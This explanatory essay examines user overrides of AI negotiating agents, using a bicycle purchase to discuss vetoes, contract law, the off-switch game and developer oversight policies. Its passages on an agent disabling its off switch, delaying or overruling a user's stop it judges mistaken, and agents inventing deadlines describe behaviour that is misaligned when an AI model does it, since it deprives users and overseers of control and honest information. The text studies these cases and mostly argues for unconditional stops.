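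A user who keeps a veto leaves the seller uncertain in a different way. After agreeing on a price, the seller may turn away other buyers, stay home for the collection and then learn that the deal is off. Suppose the user vetoes a deal with probability v, and each failure costs the seller K dollars. At price p, the seller's expected gain is

(1 − v)(p − 400) − vK

The seller will agree only if this is at least zero, so their minimum price becomes

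400 + vK / (1 − v)

With v at 0.2 and K at $20, the minimum rises from $400 to $405. If the user vetoed half of all deals, the minimum would be $420.

If the two sides meet halfway between the seller's minimum and the user's $500, a $5 rise in that minimum raises the price by only $2.50, from $450 to $452.50. The user pays the extra $2.50 in the 80% of cases where the deal goes through, or $2 on average. If each vetoed deal would have lost the user $60, the veto saves them $12 on average, for a net gain of $10.

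The seller rarely knows how often this user cancels, so it has to rely on its experience with other buyers. Users who almost never cancel therefore get worse terms because others cancel often. A marketplace could reduce this problem by showing sellers what share of a buyer's agreed deals went through.

### Using a veto to reopen the deal

A veto can protect the user from an unwanted bicycle, but it can also be a bargaining tactic. When the seller agrees to $450, the user learns that the seller will go at least that low. The user can then veto the deal and offer $430. The rules in the study by Pan and colleagues allowed this, because the two agents went on negotiating after a user refused a deal.

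Vetoing an agreed price in order to offer less works only if bargaining can continue after the veto, and it is most tempting when the veto carries no penalty. It works best once the seller has given up other options. Suppose the seller would accept as little as $400 but has a $440 offer from another buyer. The seller would reject $430 while that offer stood. After agreeing to $450 with the user's agent, the seller sends the other buyer away. If the user then vetoes the deal and offers $430, that is the best offer the seller has left, and it is above the $400 minimum.

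A seller who expects users to reopen deals will ask for more at the start. If half of users come back for another $20 off, and the seller always gives in, the seller has to agree on $460 to receive $450 on average. Users who keep to the first deal pay $10 more because of those who don't.

Reopening can also backfire, because a buyer who returns with a new offer evidently still wants the bicycle. The seller can stay at $450 and wait for the user to come back again. Schelling listed penalties for withdrawing an offer the other side has accepted among the rules that affect a negotiation, and without such a penalty the user risks little by trying to reopen.

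### When needing approval lowers the price

Needing someone else's approval can also strengthen a negotiator. Schelling describes union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 an hour and persuade their members that the employer can afford $2. The employer then faces negotiators who could not settle for much less than $2 even if they wanted to. He makes a similar point about American officials who negotiate under limits set by law when Congress will not meet in time to change them.

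The political scientist Robert Putnam developed this idea in a 1988 article on diplomacy as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, and each needs its legislature or public to ratify the result at the other. Putnam used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that would win approval at home. A negotiator with a small win-set can refuse a concession by pointing out that it would never pass. But if the win-sets are so small that they don't overlap, there is no agreement. A negotiator may also sign in good faith and then fail to get the agreement ratified, which Putnam called involuntary defection.

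In the previous calculation, the veto was equally likely at every price, as it might be if the user vetoes the deal only when the bicycle doesn't fit. Now suppose the agent needs approval from the user's employer, who is more likely to refuse a higher price. The table shows the seller's expected gain at each price if a failed deal still costs them $20.

| Agreed price | Seller's expected gain if 20% of deals fail at any price | Chance that the employer refuses | Seller's expected gain with the employer |
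|---|---|---|---|
| $420 | $12 | 0% | $20 |
| $430 | $20 | 5% | $27.50 |
| $440 | $28 | 30% | $22 |
| $450 | $36 | 50% | $15 |
| $470 | $52 | 80% | −$2 |

When vetoes don't depend on the price, the seller always gains from a higher price. With the employer, the seller does best at $430, although the user would pay up to $500. Requiring approval therefore lowers the price when the seller believes that asking for less will make a refusal much less likely.

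A higher cost of failure strengthens both effects. If each failure costs the seller $60 instead of $20, vetoes at a constant rate of 20% raise the seller's minimum to $415. But the higher cost also makes the seller more careful with a strict employer. Suppose the employer would certainly approve $430. Asking for $450 is then better for the seller only if the chance of approval is above 71% when failure costs $20, or above 82% when it costs $60.

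The seller also has to believe that the approver would refuse a higher price. An employer with a published spending rule is a more convincing approver than the agent's own user, because the seller may suspect that the user would approve $480. The approver should be hard to reach and hard to persuade, like the directors who could not meet for months. The seller must also have no simpler alternative. In the table, $430 with the employer's approval is worth $27.50 to the seller, so another buyer who offers the same $430 without needing approval would get the bicycle.

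### When an agent's acceptance binds its user

Contract law determines whether a user who has kept no veto can get out of a deal the agent has accepted. In the United States, the basic rules are in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

Section 14 of the Act, which the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* reproduces in state law, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed their actions. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The Act's drafters reasoned that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, so a user can't escape a purchase merely because they were asleep when the agent made it. The user can still object on any ground that ordinary contract law recognises.

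The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a similar text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in 2024. It has no force until a country enacts it. UNCITRAL (2025) published it with a guide that treats automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on how to decide whose action a system's output is. If they have not agreed, the output counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. To identify that person, the guide lists factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. What that person then owes depends on other law.

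Many sellers will know nothing about the user's instructions. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* suggests that courts may therefore consider apparent authority, the authority an agent seems to outsiders to have. In Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent*, the issue is whether the user's earlier delegation and the agent's later conduct together amount to agreement. If an agent agrees to pay $480 despite an instruction, hidden from the seller, to stop at $460, the user may have a complaint against the company that supplied the agent but may not be able to cancel the purchase.

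The most prominent recent American ruling on shopping agents leaves these questions open. In August 2026, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit cancelled a preliminary order against Perplexity, whose agent shops on Amazon for its users. The case concerned laws against unauthorised computer access. According to JOLT Digest, the judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon through the agent, because the agent ran locally. This resembles UNCITRAL's view of the agent as the user's tool, but it does not decide when an agent's "yes" creates a contract. Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that the court left retailers free to enforce their own terms of service and to bring contract claims. The case went back to the lower court.

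### Who can undo a mistake

Section 10 of UETA lets people cancel a deal if they made a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent and the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. In the bicycle sale, the seller might type $45 instead of $450, and the buyer's agent might accept at once. If the agent gave the seller no chance to fix the price, the seller can cancel, provided they report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything they received, and have not benefited from it. The parties cannot remove this right by agreement.

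The buyer's agent can prevent the problem by repeating the price and asking the seller to confirm it. If the seller confirms $45, this special right no longer applies, although the general law of mistake may still help them.

The Act protects a person who mistypes a price to a machine, but it gives users no equivalent right when their own agent makes the mistake. If the agent misreads $490 as $409 and accepts, that is a system error, and the outcome depends on any error-checking procedure the parties agreed to use, or on the general law of mistake.

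UNCITRAL's Article 8 would help some users in that position, but countries that adopt the Model Law can leave it out. It prevents the other side from relying on an automated action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL presents this as an exception to the principle that people who trade through automated systems bear the risk of what those systems do.

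An agent that bids $4,600 instead of $460 is an easy case. The user could not have expected this, and a seller who had been asking for $480 would surely see the mistake. At the other extreme, a user with a $500 ceiling can't object to paying $495. The case is difficult when a user lowers the ceiling from $500 to $460 but the agent still accepts $480. The user may have had no reason to expect this, but $480 is an ordinary price and the seller didn't know about the new ceiling, so Article 8 would probably not release the user.

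The result could be different if the agent had told the seller that prices above $460 needed approval, because the seller would then have had reason to doubt the acceptance. The parties can also agree on rules that differ from both articles, so a marketplace could write its own rules about who bears which mistakes. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a draft of standard terms for businesses, which the European Law Institute had not yet approved in May 2026.

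### Overrides that a seller can plan for

A seller can deal with an override more easily if they know about it in advance. The agent should therefore disclose its authority at the start, including whether it can close a deal alone and, if not, who must approve it. It does not have to reveal the user's reservation value. The agent can say "My user has until 6 p.m. to approve any deal", which gives the seller what they need to plan, without saying "I can pay up to $500", which gives away the user's whole bargaining range. It should name a figure such as $430 only if the user is prepared to lose the bicycle over it.

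Payment companies are building ways to verify such claims. Forkast's *The 9th Circuit's Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* describes a Mastercard system, launched in June 2026, that ties each agent to a verified person or business and to a spending mandate. If sellers could check that mandate without seeing the user's maximum, they would not have to rely on the agent's account of its authority.

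If the user keeps a veto and the seller is told that the deal is provisional, the seller can keep advertising the bicycle or ask another buyer to wait. If this reduces the seller's loss from a veto from $20 to $5, a 20% veto rate raises their minimum price by $1.25 instead of $5. However, the user gives up some security, because the seller may also want to stay free to accept a better offer until the deal is final.

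A shorter veto window also reduces the seller's loss. Suppose a failed deal costs the seller $2 for every hour they hold the bicycle. A ten-hour window then causes the $20 loss in the example, while a one-hour window causes a $2 loss and raises the minimum by 50 cents. But an hour doesn't help a user who is asleep or in a meeting. The agent could try to reach a deal when the user expects to be free, or ask the seller for a longer window only when the user is away.

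Another option is a withdrawal fee. If the user pays the seller $20 for each veto, failures no longer cost the seller anything, and their minimum returns to $400. Because the two sides meet halfway, the price falls by $2.50. If users still vetoed 20% of deals, the fee would leave them worse off, since they would pay an average of $4 in fees and save $2 on the price. The fee becomes worthwhile if it discourages unnecessary vetoes. A user who would lose $60 on the wrong bicycle will still pay $20 to cancel, while one who hopes to reopen the deal and save another $15 will not. If vetoes fall to 5% of deals, the average fee falls to $1.

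The fee should roughly match the seller's loss. If it is much higher, users will keep bicycles they don't want, and a dishonest seller could profit by provoking vetoes, for example by adding an inconvenient pick-up time after agreeing on the price. The user should be able to cancel without a fee when the seller changes the terms.

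## Should an agent follow an override it believes is a mistake?

Suppose the agent is about to accept the $460 offer from the earlier example, with collection on Thursday, and the user presses stop. The deal is good by the agent's figures. The user may know something the mandate leaves out, such as a dentist's appointment on Thursday, or may have misread the price. Whether the agent should obey depends on which is more likely, and on how far anyone can trust the agent to judge that.

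### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues studied a robot that can disable its own off switch. A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to do so, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In their game, the robot first chooses whether to act at once, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot aims to get the best result for the person, but only the person knows what the action is worth to them.

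The bicycle agent has the same three options. It can accept the offer, tell the user it is about to accept and give them time to stop it, or drop the deal. Suppose the deal has a 75% chance of gaining the user $40 and a 25% chance of losing them $60. Accepting at once is worth 0.75 × $40 − 0.25 × $60, or $15 on average. If the agent waits and the user never errs, the user allows the good deals and stops the bad ones, so waiting is worth 0.75 × $40, or $30 on average.

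The extra $15 comes from learning whether the user wants the deal, since they allow it if they do and stop it if they don't. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for such a user is never worse than acting alone, however confident the agent is, and is strictly better if the action could turn out either good or bad. Random stops, such as power cuts, would not have this benefit. If they blocked half of all deals regardless of value, waiting would be worth only $7.50.

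The game is about whether an agent has any reason to let its user overrule it. It omits the demand on the user's attention and the risk that the seller walks away, which set the earlier thresholds for acting, asking or waiting.

### Users who make mistakes

Real users sometimes stop good deals and let bad ones through. If the user makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case, waiting is worth

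0.75 × 40 × (1 − e) − 0.25 × 60 × e = 30 − 45e

This falls below the $15 from accepting at once when e is more than one third.

The same figures show how an agent should interpret a stop. If the user errs 10% of the time, a stop lowers the probability that the deal is good from 75% to 25%, and going ahead anyway would lose $35 on average. If the user errs 20% of the time, the probability falls to 43%, and the agent should still obey. At an error rate of one third, it falls to 60%, the earlier threshold for accepting.

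A more confident agent has less to gain from waiting and so tolerates fewer mistakes:

| Probability that the deal is good | Accepting at once | Waiting for a user who never errs | Error rate above which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $0 | $24 | 50% |
| 75% | $15 | $30 | 33% |
| 90% | $30 | $36 | 14% |
| 99% | $39 | $39.60 | 1.5% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler doesn't, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch.

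Their model of human error assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so it is more favorable to users than a constant e. In one version for the bicycle, the user wrongly stops a $40 gain 12% of the time and wrongly allows a $60 loss 5% of the time. Waiting is then worth about $25.70.

Making an agent very unsure of what its user wants might make it obedient, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies makes a robot less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. A bicycle agent that gave every offer a 50% chance of suiting its user would defer to them, but it would be poor at picking offers to show them.

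### Orders the agent can't explain

The off-switch game involves a single decision, whereas *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who gives a robot one order after another. The robot doesn't know the person's preferences but can infer them from the orders, and it decides each time whether to obey. The researchers measured the robot's obedience (how often it followed orders) and its "autonomy advantage" (how much more value it produced than a robot that always obeyed).

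A robot that infers what a person wants from all their past orders does better on average than one that always obeys, provided the person sometimes errs and the robot's model of them is right. To do better, it has to disobey sometimes. Eventually it follows an order only when the order is the best choice. The robot can improve more on the orders of a person who errs more often, but it takes longer to learn what that person wants because their orders are less reliable evidence.

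These results change when the robot's model of the person is wrong. Milli and colleagues ran simulations with ten possible actions per round, in which some robots' models left out features of the actions that a person might care about and others included irrelevant ones. Robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed.

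A bargaining agent's model could easily be missing a feature. Suppose it covers price, pick-up day and the lock, and assumes that everyone prefers to pay less. The user tells the agent to buy a bicycle from a neighbour for $470, although another seller offers an equally good one on the same terms for $450. No weights on those three issues can explain the order, so the agent treats it as a mistake. If the model had included a feature for who the seller is, the agent could have learned from the order.

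Milli and colleagues proposed a test for this problem. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten rounds in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action if that order were its only evidence about the person. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably missing something, so it keeps obeying. In the simulation, the test helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

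They concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should "err on the side of obedience" in the meantime. The study used simulated people, and each round was independent of the last. In a real negotiation, a user may need to give more than ten orders to train an agent, but many users will negotiate only one purchase, such as a bicycle.

### Who judges the user's mistakes?

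The agent has to estimate e for the calculation above, but it rarely finds out whether a deal the user stopped would have been good. If it judges each stop by its own opinion of the deal, it counts every disagreement as a mistake by the user. An agent that understands its user poorly will then often disagree with them and conclude that they are unreliable.

If the agent estimates that the user errs 40% of the time, waiting is worth $12 and ignoring the user appears to gain $3. If the true error rate is 10%, waiting is worth $25.50 and ignoring the user loses $10.50. The agent should therefore ignore the user only if its 40% estimate is right at least 78% of the time. Milli and colleagues offer a partial remedy. A robot that picks the preferences that best fit the orders so far will choose the same actions whatever error rate it assumes, provided that the person's mistakes follow the assumed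 pattern. The actions of their theoretically optimal robot can still change with the assumed rate.

Overconfidence about the deal is just as harmful. An agent that is 99% sure of a deal tolerates a user error rate of only 1.5%, so it would ignore a user who errs 10% of the time, expecting to save them about $3.40. If the true probability of a deal is 75%, ignoring the user costs them $10.50 instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent is hard to correct. An agent that follows this calculation will resist an override when it is confident and wrong, which is when the user most needs one.

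An agent may also resist an override while it looks for better evidence. In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from their decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that with other sources of information, a robot might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding. An agent negotiating over a bicycle could delay obeying a stop command while it checked the user's calendar for Thursday.

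The calculation also counts only the outcome of the deal, while a user may value making the decision. With an error rate of 40%, a user who would give up more than $3 to decide for themselves is still better off deciding. A designer could add that amount to the calculation, but the agent would then overrule the user whenever the expected gain exceeded it. Someone who thinks the $500 is theirs to waste would object to that however large the gain. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, raises a similar concern. A passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment".

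### Steering and stopping

An override can either steer the agent to a different move or stop it from making any more moves. A steering order such as "offer $430" needs the agent's cooperation, because the agent has to fit the new bid into its later offers. A stop order needs no interpretation, so a separate, much simpler program can enforce it.

A wrong order can also cost the user much more than a wrong stop, for example if they type $4,600 instead of $460. A wrong stop loses them only what they would have gained from the deal, which is $40 here and can't be more than $100 with this seller.

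These differences support giving the user an unconditional right to stop the agent and a more limited right to change single moves. The agent might immediately send any replacement bid within the mandate, but ask for confirmation before sending one that exceeds the price ceiling. Some limits on edits may also help the user, since the chip-trading experiment gave some evidence that people's edits can lower joint gains. The unconditional stop lets a user who finds these limits too strict bargain by hand instead of being stuck with an agent that refuses to do what they want.

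The best argument against an unconditional stop is that stopping can do serious damage. Suppose a factory's agent is buying electricity for the next day, and a manager misreads a price and presses stop two minutes before the market closes. The agent has the correct price, and nobody else has time to check it. A panicking manager may be wrong more often than right. The manager may even have foreseen this and told the agent in advance to ignore any last-minute change of mind.

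An agent that had itself misread the price would make the same case for carrying on, and the manager would have no time to check whether the agent was right. The factory can prepare for a mistaken stop without letting the agent decide whether the stop is a mistake. It could arrange a standing supply contract that takes effect if the agent stops, or require two managers to press the button. For the self-driving car, a parent could hold the off switch instead of the toddler, and stopping could mean pulling over safely.

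Such preparations cost money, and some tasks may have no safe state to stop in. An unconditional stop is therefore easiest to defend for ordinary purchases, such as a bicycle, where stopping only means that the user doesn't get the item.

### Warning, delaying and refusing

An agent that disagrees with an override can warn the user and then comply, or delay the move until the user confirms it, instead of obeying silently or refusing. Suppose the user errs 40% of the time, so that obeying silently is worth $12 and ignoring the user is worth $15. If a warning leads users to correct half of their mistakes, the error rate falls to 20% and obeying is worth $21. Even if the warning also leads them to abandon one in ten correct decisions, obeying is worth $18.30.

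The agent's warning has to be accurate, and some agents in the experiments by Pan and colleagues invented deadlines. The warning should give the user a fact they can check in the record, such as "The seller has come down by $10 in each of the last three rounds," rather than only add pressure with a line like "You will regret this."

Delaying an override can have the same effect as refusing it. If an agent waits one minute before obeying a stop command and accepts the seller's offer in the meantime, the stop comes too late. An agent should therefore delay only overrides that would commit the user to something. Even then, delaying an acceptance can lose a good offer.

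For the bicycle buyer, the rules might look like this:

| The user's override | The agent's response |
|---|---|
| Stop bidding | Stops at once, then lists any offers that are still open |
| Send $430 instead of $444 | Sends it, and warns the user if the seller has threatened to leave |
| Send $4,440 instead of $444 | Holds the bid until the user confirms it |
| Tell the seller about a rival offer that doesn't exist | Refuses, and offers to send an honest message |

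The refusal in the last row protects the seller from a lie and doesn't depend on an estimate of how often the user makes mistakes. Refusing the $430 bid because the agent expects it to fail would protect the user from their own decision, which is much harder to justify when the agent could warn them instead.

### A stop that breaks a promise

Suppose the agent tells a bicycle seller at 4 p.m. that its $450 bid will stand until 6 p.m., and the seller turns away another buyer. At 5 p.m. the user presses stop. The agent makes no more moves, but the bid is still open. If the seller accepts it at 5.30 p.m., the user has probably bought the bicycle. The screen should therefore show the open bid and the promise to hold it until 6 p.m. as soon as the agent stops, and let the user choose whether to leave the bid open or try to withdraw it.

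Withdrawing the bid would break the promise and might leave the seller without a buyer. That gives the agent a reason to warn the user, but not to keep running. If a promise could override a stop, a seller could disable the off switch by getting the agent to promise to finish the negotiation. A faulty agent could do the same by making promises nobody asked for.

The user is responsible for the promise, since the agent made it on their behalf. They can keep it by leaving the bid open, or break it and pay the seller for the lost sale. Meanwhile, ordinary software can send the seller a fixed message that the agent has stopped and that the bid remains open until 6 p.m. unless the user withdraws it. The seller then won't waste the hour waiting for an answer about the lock. The agent can also avoid the conflict by promising less, such as that the bid is open until 6 p.m. "unless my user withdraws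 it".

### What developers have published

OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. A Japanese news report, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (日本時事新聞, 2026), describes a new principle on supporting oversight and correction. Models must cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or shut them down, and must obey instructions to pause or abandon a task. They must do so even when confident in their own judgment, because it may still be wrong. A model that disagrees can raise concerns through legitimate channels but may not hide information or obstruct the correction.

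OpenAI's Model Spec puts the duty to cooperate with shutdown at its highest level, "Root", which no instruction in a conversation can override. The previous version, from August, told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal but had no separate section on cooperating with it. The new version also requires specific permission for side effects that harm other people more than social norms allow, which might cover leaving a seller stranded. But OpenAI moved that rule from the highest level to one that users can change, so the duty to stop should presumably come first.

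For steering, the Spec recommends something close to a warning. In one of its examples, a user who once asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse now wants a lava cake. The model should ask whether this is a deliberate exception or whether the user would like to wait before deciding, because just ordering the cake would ignore the earlier request and refusing would give it too much weight. A bicycle buyer who had said "don't let me go above $460 in the heat of the moment" and then ordered a bid of $480 would get a similar question.

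Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as warning people about a bad decision but letting them make it. He broadly approves of the new section on oversight, but objects that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and don't help a model with difficult cases. The lava cake is cheap, and nothing is lost if the user takes a minute to answer. It is less clear what the model should do about the $480 bid if the seller's offer expires in ten seconds. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

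Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules. An agent buying a bicycle under this code would lose the bicycle rather than exceed a price ceiling. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

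Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, went further in October, arguing that companies shouldn't rely on a model's good behaviour at all. *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that an authorised person should "always be able to pause or shut down a model mid-task". He compared models to powerful insiders, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's control without being malicious, and wanted the controls on what a model can do to sit outside the model.

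This approach avoids the problem of estimating e, because the model does not control whether the stop works. In the bicycle sale, a separate program would send the agent's messages to the seller and check for a stop before each one. The agent could still calculate that the user was wrong to give up the $460 offer and tell them so, but it could not send the acceptance.
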